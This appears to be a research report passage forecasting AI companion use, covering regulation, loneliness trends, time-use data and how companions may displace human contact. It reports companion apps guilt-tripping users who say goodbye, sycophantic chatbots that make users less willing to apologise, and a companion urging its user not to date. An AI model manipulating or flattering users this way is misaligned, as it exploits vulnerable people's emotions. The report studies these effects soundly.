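Companion apps can keep people talking by making it awkward to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), a Harvard study, examined how these apps reply when a user says goodbye. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o play a human user, chat with apps including PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and then say it was leaving. Two coders independently sorted the replies into six kinds of emotional manipulation. For example, some companions implied that the user was hurting them by leaving, and others pressed the user with questions.

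If these tactics work, they will lengthen conversations more than they increase the number of daily users. Someone who chats three times a day and stays two minutes longer each time because of a plea not to go spends six more minutes a day with the companion, but was already a daily user. The tactics therefore matter more for displacement, which depends on time spent, than for adoption. They could even lower the adoption ceiling if people find them irritating and delete the app.

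### State laws in force and due in 2027

California and New York already regulate companion chatbots, and both have passed stricter laws that begin in 2027. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains California's rules. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* and the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) give the details of New York's.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main requirements |
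|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Tell users that they are talking to AI and keep a protocol for suicide and self-harm. For known minors, also suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable steps to prevent sexual content |
| New York's earlier companion law | In force | Make reasonable efforts to detect talk of suicide or self-harm, and refer the user to crisis services |
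| New York's law on unsafe features | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Withhold twelve kinds of feature from anyone whom the company has not established to be an adult |
| California's Adam's Law | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July | Determine every user's age or protect everyone as a child. Companies that admit children must assess risks, undergo audits and turn off lasting memory and push notifications by default |

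The laws already in force probably have little effect on adoption. Lonely adults who open Replika already know it is software, and a referral to a crisis line does not take away anything they came for.

New York's new law goes much further. Its list of unsafe features includes flattery, personal opinions, unprompted questions about how the user feels, and any suggestion that the chatbot has human emotions or a personal relationship with the user. The chatbot may not draw on personal matters that the user disclosed in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before. Without these features, little of a companion would remain. Companies could face penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

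The law's definition covers any generative AI that answers people in an ongoing, adaptive way, which appears to include ChatGPT. The law exempts chatbots for customer service and technical help, but only if they cannot discuss other subjects. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who questions "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A company unsure where that line falls may make its assistant colder than the law requires.

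Adults will notice these laws mainly through age checks. In New York, a company can accept a user's word that they are under 18, but must verify a claim to be an adult. The company must offer at least one method that either requires no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. In California, phones and app stores will pass an age bracket to each app, so many adults may hardly notice the check. People who use a chatbot in a web browser may have to provide a facial scan or an identity document instead.

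California's law also gives companies a reason to exclude children altogether. A company that excludes them has to check users' ages and explain publicly how it does so, but it avoids the risk assessments and audits. Exclusion may be the cheapest choice for a small app with few paying teenagers.

There are nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety, according to Ambrose (2026) in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Ambrose argues that differing state rules would complicate compliance, and that age verification and blanket bans have proved ineffective for social media. If Ambrose is right that these measures don't work, they would also do little to slow adoption. The cost of compliance could still push users towards general assistants, whose owners can afford lawyers in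 every state.

### Congress, federal regulators and other countries

Congress has not yet passed a law on AI companions. The strictest proposal is the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and make it a crime for a company's chatbot to engage in sexually explicit conduct with a minor. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Senator Hawley's office, 2026).

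The House of Representatives has taken a milder approach. On 29 June it voted 267 to 117 for the KIDS Act, a broad bill on children's online safety that would require parental controls for AI chatbots. States could still pass stricter rules, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Supporters of a rival Senate bill want platforms to have a legal duty to prevent harm to children. In October, Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reported that the two chambers were still divided on that duty, with members on each side refusing to compromise. Even if the House bill became law, it would probably have little effect on adults' use of AI companions.

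In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information on their companion chatbots, including how the companies make money from engagement. The FTC used a power that allows it to study an industry without a specific law-enforcement purpose, so the inquiry itself can't force a company to change its product. But what the agency learns could lead to a case later.

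The states have been more aggressive. Eight of them sued OpenAI in October 2026, and Levy reports that they accuse the company of hurting children and deceiving adults. The claim about adults matters more for this forecast because a court order or settlement could change the version of ChatGPT that adults use.

China's 2026 national rules exempt work assistants, so they could slow adoption of apps such as Xingye but have little effect on Doubao, which has many more users. The European Union has no separate law for companions, but its AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. A companion that pleads with a vulnerable user not to leave might fall under that ban, though proving significant harm would be difficult.

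### Character.AI and its under-18 users

Much of the pressure for new rules came from the deaths of two American teenagers. Sewell Setzer III, who had formed an attachment to a Character.AI chatbot, died by suicide in February 2024 at age 14. Adam Raine, who had confided in ChatGPT, died by suicide in April 2025 at age 16. Their parents sued the companies, alleging that the chatbots contributed to the deaths. Both mothers were present when the Senate committee approved the GUARD Act, according to Tech Oversight (2026), a campaign group that supports the bill.

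Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s in late 2025, before any American law required it. Its monthly audience fell, but the timing of the fall is too uncertain to attribute it to the new policy, and the company's totals don't show where its younger users went. The policy would reduce companionship use only if those users stopped altogether, but a 16-year-old who lost access could instead have claimed to be an adult, switched to one of the many smaller companion apps or started confiding in ChatGPT.

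One company's ban on companions is therefore weak evidence of how a ban across all companies would work. It does show that lawsuits can change a product faster than legislation can. Companies that fear lawsuits may also restrict what adults can do, because age checks are expensive and sometimes wrong.

### Public attitudes

Americans are about twice as likely to think that chatbots hurt lonely people as to think that they help. In June 2026, Pew asked 3,488 adults whether AI chatbots do more to help or hurt people who use them for support with loneliness. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 39% said hurt, 19% said help and 27% were not sure.

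| Age | More to hurt | More to help | Not sure | "Hurt" as a share of those who chose either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 49% | 23% | 15% | 68% |
| 30 to 49 | 40% | 23% | 25% | 63% |
| 50 to 64 | 36% | 19% | 29% | 65% |
| 65 and over | 32% | 11% | 40% | 74% |

Among people who take a side, adults under 30 are about as negative as everyone else, as the last column, calculated from Pew's figures, shows. They seem the most hostile overall mainly because they are less likely to be unsure. So the survey doesn't suggest that a generation is turning against companions, or that familiarity has made young people more favourable, even though they are the most likely to use chatbots for emotional support.

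Whether people think chatbots help or hurt depends on the problem. On stress, adults under 30 were almost evenly divided, with 32% answering "hurt" and 30% "help". Among English-speaking Asian Americans, more thought chatbots helped with loneliness (37%) than thought they hurt (25%). A company that presents its assistant as a way to unwind might meet less resistance than one selling an artificial friend.

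A single survey can't show whether stigma is rising or falling, and Pew asked about harm rather than embarrassment. Someone may think chatbots are bad for lonely people and still use one without shame, or think them harmless and never admit to using one. Lower stigma would probably raise the maximum level of companion use, though perhaps only once the product improves, as with online dating. Some of any increase in reported use would come from existing users becoming willing to admit it.

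### Whether limits on minors reduce adult use

The panel's forecast counts only adults, so keeping children away from companions cannot lower it immediately. It could lower adult use later if people who start in their teens are more likely to continue. The size of that reduction depends mostly on how quickly people quit.

The lasting effect of a ban for minors would depend on how quickly daily users quit. Without a ban, a 15-year-old who started using a companion every day in 2027 would be 24 in 2036. If 20% of daily users quit each year, the chance that this person would still be using one without a break is about 13% (0.8 to the ninth power). An early start would then hardly matter, and a ban would mostly delay first use until adulthood. If only 5% quit each year, the chance is 63%, and a ban could prevent a long-lasting habit. KrASIA reported that users in China abandoned companion apps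 within days, which suggests fast quitting, but those users were new to the apps, and people who have relied on a companion for a year may behave very differently.

Restrictions on minors would have only a modest effect on adult use by 2036, even if the effect lasted into adulthood. People aged 8 to 17 at the start of 2027 will make up roughly 15% of American adults ten years later. Suppose that, without restrictions, 20% of them would use a companion daily, compared with 10% of older adults (both figures are invented). Then 11.5% of all adults would be daily users. If nationwide restrictions permanently halved use in the younger group, that share would be 10%. The difference would grow after 2036 as more people who grew up under the restrictions reached adulthood.

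Rules on minors could reduce adult use mainly by changing the product that adults get. California lets companies skip age checks if they give every user the protections meant for children, and New York's law lets a company withhold the listed features from everybody. A company that earns little from companionship might do this with a general assistant. Adults would then have a chatbot that didn't remember their personal problems from one day to the next or ask about them, and more of them would probably stop using it as a companion. In the simple model above, if the share of users who stop each year rose from 20% to 30%, the ceiling would fall from 4.8% to 3.2% of adults.

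## Trends in loneliness and time spent with other people

Many of the experts who forecast heavy use of AI companions expected loneliness to create the demand. Americans spend less time together than they did twenty years ago, and the decline has been steepest among young people. Loneliness has changed much less, at least on the measures that national surveys repeat from year to year.

### How researchers measure loneliness

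The best-known loneliness questionnaire is the UCLA Loneliness Scale. In its usual form, people rate 20 items from 1 to 4, so totals run from 20 to 80. Researchers have not agreed on a score above which someone counts as lonely, so the scale gives a group's average score rather than a count of lonely people.

England's official survey, the *Community and Engagement Survey 2025/26* (2026), asks people directly how often they feel lonely, and 7% of those aged 16 and over answered often or always. It also asks how often they lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated, and adds the answers into a score from 3 to 9. On that measure, 9% scored 8 or 9, which counts as high loneliness. The survey includes the indirect questions because people understand "lonely" differently and some are reluctant to admit being lonely.

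The cut-off makes a bigger difference than the wording. The Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) also counted British adults who felt lonely "some of the time", and got 23%. Surveys also cover different periods. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, uses the past four weeks in *Trends in social connections*, while Gallup's *U.S. Depression Rate Remains Elevated* (2026) uses the previous day. The highest figure comes from Verasight's *More than half feel they lack companionship* (2026), which used only one of the indirect questions.

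| Who counts as lonely | Population | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely most or all of the past four weeks (OECD) | 22 European countries | 2022 | 5.8% |
| Lonely often or always (*Community and Engagement Survey 2025/26*) | England, 16 and over | 2025/26 | 7% |
| Lonely "a lot of the day yesterday" (Gallup) | US adults | Early 2026 | About 20% |
| Lonely often, always or some of the time (ONS) | Adults in Great Britain | January 2026 | 23% |
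| Lack companionship at least some of the time (Verasight) | US adults | May 2026 | 55% |

How a survey recruits participants also affects its estimate of loneliness. Researchers at Imperial College London surveyed 135,725 volunteers in England in 2023, and almost one in six felt lonely often or always, more than twice the official share. O'Hare explains in *One in six adults in England report persistent loneliness, major study finds* that people with a personal interest in a subject are more likely to volunteer, so the researchers warn against applying the figure to the whole population.

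The World Health Organization (WHO) Commission on Social Connection also estimated in June 2025 that one in six people is lonely, but its estimate covers the whole world. WHO's *From loneliness to social connection* (2025) estimates that loneliness affects 17% to 21% of people aged 13 to 29, and about 24% of people in low-income countries compared with 11% in richer ones. These figures combine data from 2014 to 2023, so they don't show whether loneliness is rising.

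### Whether loneliness has risen

Loneliness in the United States rose during the pandemic, fell, and then partly rose again. Gallup's measure of daily loneliness averaged 23% in 2020 and early 2021, was 17% or 18% through much of 2022 to 2024, and has been about 20% since. *Daily Loneliness Afflicts One in Five in U.S.* reports that the monthly figure reached 25% three times during the pandemic. These readings start in 2020, so they can't show whether 20% is high compared with earlier years such as 2015.

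In the English series, which goes back further, 5% or 6% of people felt lonely often or always between 2013/14 and 2017/18. The share has stayed close to its present 7% since 2018/19, so the small rise came before both the pandemic and ChatGPT. On the broader ONS measure, loneliness seemed to increase in the first year of the pandemic and has been fairly stable since March 2021, when it was 25%.

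Across the 22 European countries, more people were occasionally lonely in 2022 than in 2018, but the share who felt lonely most or all of the time barely changed, from 5.7% to 5.8%. The share who never felt lonely fell from 59% to 51%, and by 14 percentage points in the youngest group. The OECD survey took place soon after the lockdowns, so some of this change may have been temporary. Young Norwegians became less lonely between 2021 and 2025, but in England and Canada loneliness had not fallen back by 2023 or 2024.

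Researchers study longer trends with cross-temporal meta-analysis, which collects average scores from many studies and relates them to the year of each study. *Is loneliness in emerging adults increasing over time?* (2021) applied this method to young adults over 43 years, up to 2019. According to Ruhr University Bochum (2021), their loneliness rose by about 0.56 standard deviations on the UCLA scale, which the lead author, Susanne Bücker, called "relatively small". Spread evenly, that is about 0.13 standard deviations a decade. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen young adult at the end of the period would have about a 65% chance of being lonelier than one at the start. PsyPost points out that the study does not show whether people of all ages became lonelier or only each new generation of young adults.

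Other studies of this type have produced different results. *Increasing loneliness in Japan, 1983–2023* (Homma and Takase, 2026) cites an earlier analysis in which loneliness fell among American high school and university students between 1978 and 2009. Its own analysis of 81 Japanese studies found a rise overall, but when the data were split by age, the rise was clear only among adolescents. The correlation between year and average score was 0.43 without three outliers and 0.21 with them. Scores also varied with which Japanese translation of the questionnaire was used, so part of the apparent trend could reflect changes in the questionnaire.

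Among older people, loneliness has mostly been flat or falling. *Have Middle-Aged and Older Americans Become Lonelier?* found that loneliness decreased between 1998 and 2018. In Sweden, *National trends in loneliness and social isolation in older adults* found no significant change between 1992 and 2021. Norwegians aged 70 and over became less lonely between 1984 and 2019, according to research reviewed in *Trends in loneliness in 17 European countries between 2006 and 2015*. A slow rise in loneliness among young people can therefore leave a national average almost unchanged.

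### Minutes spent with other people

Time diaries show a clearer change. Interviewers for the American Time Use Survey ask people to go through the previous day, activity by activity. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) reports that Americans aged 15 and over spent an average of 35 minutes a day socializing in 2025, down from 41 minutes in 2015. Twenty years ago the average was 45 minutes, according to *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing* (Pandey, 2026). For people aged 15 to 24, the average fell from an hour to 35 minutes.

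| Age | Socializing in 2025, minutes a day | Games and leisure computer use in 2025, minutes a day |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 19 | 38 | 92 |
| 20 to 24 | 31 | 65 |
| 25 to 34 | 35 | 55 |
| 35 to 44 | 35 | 26 |
| 45 to 54 | 34 | 23 |
| 55 to 64 | 40 | 16 |
| 65 to 74 | 33 | 26 |
| 75 and over | 34 | 29 |
| Everyone | 35 | 37 |

Young people used to socialize much more than older people but no longer do. Nationally, the average time spent socializing has fallen entirely because fewer people socialize on a given day. On an average day in 2025, 30% of people socialized, down from 38% in 2015. Those who did spent about 115 minutes on it, slightly more than the 108 minutes that the 2015 figures imply. The share may have stopped falling, since Marketplace's *Latest time use survey shows Americans are spending more time at home* (2025) also gives 30% for 2024.

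The 35-minute figure excludes some contact with other people. The survey records only the main activity, so dinner with friends counts as eating. Phone calls, texts and video calls are in a separate category, which also includes mail and email and averaged 11 minutes a day.

The 2025 figure may also be slightly too high. Because of a government shutdown, the survey has no diaries for 30 September to 11 November, and the statisticians used the rest of the quarter, which includes Thanksgiving and Christmas, to represent the missing weeks. Socializing averaged 41 minutes a day in that quarter and about 33 in the other three. The Bureau says its data have shown little seasonal variation in the past, but it can't measure the shutdown's effect.

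Time spent alone has risen more than time spent socializing has fallen. Americans aged 15 to 29 spent about four hours a day alone in 2010 and six in 2023, according to Our World in Data's *Young Americans spend much more time alone*. The increase was about 20% for people aged 30 to 44 and 10% for those 45 and over. "Alone" here means that nobody else is physically present, so a video call counts as time alone, and so would time with an AI companion.

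British time-use diaries show that people can spend more time alone without spending less leisure time with others. In *All by myself*, Pandya (2026) found that men aged 18 to 29 spent about six and a half waking hours a day alone in 2023, two hours more than in 2014–15. For women of that age, the increase was an hour and a half. Yet both groups also spent about 15 minutes more a day on leisure with others. Paid work done alone was the biggest cause of the increase in time alone among working-age people, and working from home accounted for two-thirds of the rise in solitary work. Women over 60 and men over 70 spent less time alone than in 2014–15.

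The OECD found that the share of people in 21 continental European countries who met friends every day fell from 21% in 2006 to 16% in 2015 and 12% in 2022. The share in daily contact with friends by phone or online rose from 24% to 28% between 2006 and 2022. People aged 16 to 24 had the steepest fall in meetings between 2015 and 2022, but they were the only age group whose remote contact did not increase.

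### The dispute over a loneliness epidemic

People who accept the Surgeon General's declaration of a loneliness epidemic can cite the time diaries and the results for young adults in the 43-year study. They can also cite the health risks. WHO's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) links loneliness to more than 871,000 deaths a year. Sceptics can cite the flat English and European series and the decline in loneliness among older Americans.

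The two sides are partly measuring different things, since someone who works from home by choice may spend more time alone without feeling lonelier. Homma and Takase cite research in which lonely and non-lonely young people spent the same amount of time alone. Phone and online contact may also have made up for some of the lost in-person contact, though evidently less so for young people.

The evidence suggests that loneliness has risen slowly among young people in several countries, and that probably more people of all ages now feel lonely occasionally. It doesn't show a general surge in severe loneliness. But the deaths and illness that researchers associate with loneliness depend on how many people are lonely, so a high level of loneliness can be a serious health problem even if it is stable.

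### How much loneliness could add to demand

Loneliness probably explains only a small part of the age gap in the use of AI companions, and familiarity with chatbots probably matters more. In Pew's American survey, adults under 30 were seven times as likely as those 65 and over to use a chatbot for companionship. If loneliness were the main reason, it should differ between age groups by a roughly similar ratio. In Britain, 27% of people aged 16 to 29 feel lonely at least some of the time, compared with 16% of those aged 70 and over, a ratio of only 1.7. This comparison is imperfect because the two countries may differ.

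Use has also grown without a matching rise in loneliness. ChatGPT use among US adults more than doubled between 2023 and 2026, while Gallup's loneliness figure rose by about 3 points. Only a fifth of the companion users in Elon University's poll had turned to AI for company when lonely. These group comparisons are indirect evidence, but the 12-month panel study of adults in four Western countries tests the link between loneliness and use in individuals.

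Even if loneliness and companion use are strongly linked, a rise in loneliness would add little to total use. Suppose that 20% of adults are lonely, and that 7% of lonely adults and 2% of other adults use a companion every day (both usage rates are invented). Daily use is then 3% of adults, which is the best guess from existing polls. If loneliness returned to its pandemic peak of 25%, daily use would rise to only 3.25%. If only lonely people used companions, and daily use still started at 3%, the same rise in loneliness would bring it to 3.75%.

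The expert panel's medians imply that daily use will roughly quadruple between 2025 and 2036. Even if every user were lonely, loneliness alone could produce that growth only if about 80% of adults were lonely. Growth that large would therefore require people at any given level of loneliness to become much more willing to use a companion. Loneliness may still affect who adopts first. Gallup found that 25% of American men aged 15 to 34 felt lonely on a given day, compared with 15% of young men across OECD countries. Young American women were only slightly lonelier than their OECD peers.

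### The trend before AI companions

Few people used AI companions before 2022, so researchers have to compare any later change in social contact with the trend that was already under way.

| Measure | Trend before 2022 | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Socializing, Americans 15 and over | 45 minutes a day around 2005, 41 in 2015 | −0.4 minutes |
| Time alone, Americans aged 15 to 29 | 18% higher in 2019 than in 2010 | About +5 minutes a day |
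| Meeting friends daily, 21 European countries | 21% in 2006, 16% in 2015 | −0.6 points |
| Meeting friends daily, Europeans aged 16 to 24 | 53% in 2006, 44% in 2015 | −1 point |
| Loneliness of young adults | Up 0.56 standard deviations in 43 years to 2019 | +0.013 standard deviations |

The European decline continued at almost the same pace until 2022, despite the pandemic. The pandemic made more difference in the United States, where young people's daily time alone grew by about 16 minutes a year between 2019 and 2023, three times as fast as before. Our World in Data dates the sharp rise to the pandemic.

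If the average time Americans spent socializing had kept falling by 0.4 minutes a year after 2015, it would have reached 37 minutes a day in 2025 instead of 35. AI companions could explain only part of the extra 2-minute decline. If 3% of adults spent half an hour a day with one, and all of that time replaced socializing, the national average would drop by 0.9 minutes. The pandemic and the spread of working from home are more likely causes.

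From 2015 to 2025, the decline in socializing averaged 0.6 minutes a year. If socializing keeps falling by 0.4 to 0.6 minutes a year, it will reach 28 to 31 minutes a day by 2036 without any effect from companions. If a quarter of adults also use a companion for 30 minutes a day by then, and each minute replaces 0.2 minutes of contact, the average would fall by a further 1.5 minutes, which is less than the uncertainty in the trend. A recovery in socializing would be just as hard to interpret, because people might be returning to offices and old habits.

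## How companions could replace human contact or add to it

The estimate that companions might take 1.5 minutes a day from the average adult's social contact by 2036 rests on an assumed displacement rate of 0.2. The true rate could be higher or negative. Talking to a companion can change a person's other relationships in several ways, some of which have opposite effects.

### Ways companions could displace people

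Time with a companion usually replaces time spent on something else, though often that will be television or sleep rather than human contact. *What Are We Not Doing When We're Online* (Wallsten, 2013) used about 124,000 American time diaries from 2003 to 2011 to estimate what people gave up for leisure online. Each minute of online leisure was associated with 0.05 fewer minutes of socializing in person, about 0.15 fewer of television and video, 0.27 fewer of work and 0.12 fewer of sleep. These are correlations, and some people may have gone online because their friends were busy that day.

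Earlier research at Stanford University pointed to more displacement. In a 2004 survey of 4,839 Americans, internet use cut into time with family and friends more than into time watching television, according to ClickZ's *Internet Edges Out Family Time More Than TV Time*. Nie, Hillygus and Erbring (2008), in *Internet Use, Interpersonal Relations, and Sociability*, also concluded that time online competes with face-to-face time, and does so more on weekends than on weekdays. Wallsten's measure leaves out email and online games, so the studies did not cover exactly the same activities. If timing matters as much for companions, an hour of chat on a Saturday will displace more human contact than an hour on a Tuesday. A chat during a drive to work may displace none, unless the driver used to phone a friend from the car.

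A companion can also remove the reason for a conversation. Someone who comes home upset and would normally call their sister might tell a chatbot instead, feel better, and no longer want to call. If the chat took ten minutes and the call would have taken thirty, each minute with the companion displaced three minutes of human contact. The displacement rate can therefore exceed 1, which would be impossible if companions only competed for time. De Freitas notes that a third of the teenagers in the Common Sense Media survey had chosen an AI companion over a real person for an important or serious conversation.

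Such choices can become a habit. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) describes people who go to an assistant for an ordinary task, mention a problem and receive an unexpectedly comforting reply. They then think better of AI as a source of support and become more likely to turn to it next time. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that support from AI shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it. But these were stated preferences, and the lab studies compared AI only with a human stranger, a choice few people face when they want to talk about a bad day.

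De Freitas suggests that companions might also use up people's wish to look after someone. Some apps respond to a goodbye as if the companion were hurt. A user who feels responsible for the companion's happiness may have less care to give to other people. De Freitas thinks older people who have lost relatives or pets could be particularly vulnerable, along with adolescents. If so, among users who get the same amount of comfort from a companion, those who feel more responsible for it should tend to withdraw more from people.

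Companions are also easier to get along with than people, and users may come to expect the same of their friends. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested part of this process and found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. Even when Reddit users had voted that a post's writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

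Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Half of the chatbots were sycophantic, meaning excessively agreeable. People who talked to one of these were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In a second experiment, 804 people read about hypothetical conflicts, and the reduction was 28%. Participants nevertheless rated the agreeable answers as better and were more willing to use that chatbot again. The researchers asked about intentions straight after a single conversation, so nobody knows whether participants went on to apologise less. Both groups used AI, so the result reflects the chatbot's agreeableness rather than the effect of using a chatbot.

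Over time, the effect may spread to human company in general, as the title of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) indicates. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of romantic relationships with AI, some young adults described relationships that let them focus almost entirely on their own needs. Others were spending more and more time with a companion and less with their friends.

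Making companions less flattering would solve only part of this problem. Knox and colleagues distinguish sycophancy from what they call unconditional amiability. A companion can correct its user's mistakes and still never get angry, however badly the user behaves. If users can also reset it to a point before an argument, they get no practice at making up. A few companions discourage human relationships outright. One Replika user wrote that his companion had repeatedly asked him not to date anyone else, although few companion users in the Elon University poll reported anything similar.

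People may also stop asking each other for help. *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025) lists reasons computing students hesitate to ask classmates: they don't want to be a burden, look incompetent or be refused. A chatbot removes all three worries. One interviewee in *From Content to Strategy* (2026), a study of people who ask AI how to deal with others, felt embarrassed asking people for help, as though it meant owing them a favour. But owing favours is one way acquaintances become friends. A student who asks about an assignment may stay to talk about something else, and the classmate may need help the following week. Once most students ask a chatbot, those who would rather ask a person have fewer people to study with.

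### Ways companions could add to human contact

In the Common Sense Media survey, 18% of teenagers used companions to practise social interactions. Someone who has practised inviting a classmate to lunch may be more willing to do it. Whether the practice helps is much less certain, because a companion that accepts every invitation does little to prepare them for a classmate who says no. De Freitas cites a study in which people who saw their companion as more humanlike reported larger effects on their dealings with other people, but the users judged those effects themselves.

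Comfort from a companion can reduce human contact or increase it. A lonely person who is comforted loses a reason to phone a friend, but if anxiety was keeping them at home, the comfort may make it possible to go out. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) cites research in which users said companions helped them stay emotionally steady around other people.

A chatbot can also advise its user to contact someone. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the less agreeable chatbot was more likely to mention the other person in a conflict and that person's point of view, which may be why its users were more willing to make up. Most people interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* wanted this kind of advice. They complained that friends and family back them unconditionally, whereas AI could look at a problem from several angles.

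That seems to contradict the finding that AI models side with users more than humans do. Both could be true, because the human advisers in that comparison were Reddit users and newspaper-style advice columnists, who have less reason than a friend to be kind. Many interviewees also said AI was their last resort, and one turned to it after finding other people's answers unsatisfactory. In that case, the chatbot added to human advice rather than replacing it.

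Companions displace the least human contact when nobody else is available, such as when friends are asleep or busy. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), which studied people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health concerns, quotes one person who started using a chatbot because therapy was too expensive. Another used AI but still talked things through with trusted people.

But someone who starts using a companion at three in the morning may later use it when friends are awake. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely heavily on companions, concludes that these uses can supplement human connection but can replace offline conversation once the companion is easier to reach than other people. An isolated person has no conversations to replace, but might have tried harder to make friends without a companion, and a study lasting a few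 weeks would not detect that loss.

### What earlier technologies did to social life

The clearest evidence that a new pastime can reduce social contact comes from television. *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (Olken, 2009) compared more than 600 villages on the Indonesian island of Java, where mountains block the signal to some places but not to others nearby. This is more reliable than comparing heavy and light viewers, since people may watch more where there is little else to do. Each extra channel was associated with 14 more minutes of television and radio a day and 7% fewer social groups in the village, and the typical adult took part in 4% fewer types of social activity over three months. Villagers also reported less trust in others and did not replace the lost groups with informal gatherings. Fewer people came to meetings about local road-building, though theft from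 the road projects did not increase.

These losses are small per minute of viewing. Adults went to about 11 group meetings in three months, or about 15 minutes a day, assuming each meeting lasted two hours. If attendance fell by 4%, as the variety of activities did, each adult lost about 0.6 minutes of meetings a day while spending 14 more minutes on television and radio. The displacement rate would be roughly 0.04, close to Wallsten's 0.05 for online leisure. Because nearly everybody watched, even a rate this low coincided with a noticeable decline in village social life.

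Findings about the early internet changed within a few years. Kraut and colleagues' *Internet Paradox* (1998) followed 169 people in 73 Pittsburgh households through their first year or two online. Those who used the internet more talked less with their families, had shrinking social circles and became lonelier and more depressed, even though they used it heavily to communicate. The 2002 follow-up, *Internet Paradox Revisited*, surveyed 208 people from the same project and found that most of these harms had disappeared.

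*Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001) reports that heavier internet use still went with more stress, but no longer with more loneliness, and that depressive symptoms now fell as use rose. The researchers could not tell whether the change came from participants getting better at using the internet or from more of their friends and relatives coming online.

They also recruited people who had recently bought a computer or a television, and offered free internet access to a random half of the computer buyers. Within six months, 84% of the other half had gone online anyway, compared with 94% of those with the offer. The two groups were too similar for the experiment to work, so the researchers compared heavier and lighter users instead. Heavier users saw slightly more of their friends and family in person as the year went on. But while extraverts who used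 the internet more became less lonely, introverts who used it more became lonelier, a pattern the researchers call "rich get richer".

Broadband had different effects in Britain and Germany. *Broadband Internet and Social Capital* (Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues, 2021) used the fact that British homes farther from a telephone exchange had slower connections. Engineers had laid out the network in the 1930s, so the distance did not depend on how much anyone wanted the internet. Living 1.8 kilometres closer to the exchange reduced the likelihood of taking part in civic organisations by 4.7% between 2005 and 2017, but had no significant effect on relationships with friends.

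Bauernschuster, Falck and Woessmann, in *Surfing Alone?*, studied East Germans who could not get broadband because the telephone company had installed an incompatible type of cable in the 1990s. They found no evidence that broadband harmed social life. People with broadband scored higher on a combined index of social activities, though the estimates based on the cables were imprecise. Geraci and colleagues suggest that Britain and Germany differed because Britons used the internet more for shopping and private entertainment, while Germans were keener to keep in touch and take part in community affairs.

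In the best-known deactivation experiment, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of American Facebook users to leave the site for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day for the users, who spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. Their well-being improved slightly. Facebook had evidently been displacing some human contact, even though its purpose is to connect people.

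### What carries over to a technology that talks back

In Britain, broadband reduced civic activity but not friendships. This offers little reassurance about companions, because a companion appears to listen to people's worries and so competes with conversations that broadband did not displace. For people who confide in a companion, the displacement rate could be well above the 0.04 or 0.05 estimated for older media. For those who use one as an interactive story, the rate may be about the same as for older media, because the story would mostly replace television.

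The recovery in Pittsburgh may not happen with companions either. If people recovered because their friends came online, companion users won't benefit in the same way, because two friends who each get a companion gain no new way to reach each other. If people recovered because they learned to use the internet better, companion users might also learn to use companions better.

It is also hard to say whether introverts would do worse again. In 1998 a shy person who went online for company still had to approach other people, whereas a companion responds warmly to anyone. Shy users may get more comfort from a companion than shy people got from the early internet, and have less reason to seek human company.

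The lessons about method are more dependable. It is hard to keep a comparison group from using a product once it is cheap and popular, and free assistants already offer companionship. This favours deactivation experiments, in which existing users stop using the product. Results can also go out of date quickly. The Pittsburgh findings changed in under three years, and the companions of 2036 will differ from today's at least as much as the internet of 1998 differed from that of 1995.

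### From individual users to the whole population

Suppose that 15% of adults use a companion for 60 minutes a day and the displacement rate is 0.3, all of them invented figures. Multiplying the three gives the average loss of human contact:

0.15 × 60 × 0.3 = 2.7 minutes a day per adult

Each user loses 18 minutes of socializing a day (60 × 0.3), or about 110 hours a year. Averaged over all adults, the loss is 2.7 minutes a day. Americans socialize for an average of 35 minutes a day, so the loss is about half of that average per user and about 8% per adult. At the current rate of decline, socializing would fall by another 2.7 minutes in roughly five to seven years even without companions.

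A displacement rate of 0.3 is high by past standards. In Wallsten's data, each minute online was associated with 0.29 fewer minutes of all other leisure combined. At a rate of 0.05, the same companion use would reduce socializing by 0.45 minutes per adult and 3 minutes per user.

The same national average can come from a mild loss among many users or a severe loss among a few.

| Who uses companions | Share of adults | Minutes of use a day | Displacement rate | Loss per user | Loss per adult |
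|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users alike | 15% | 60 | 0.3 | 18 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
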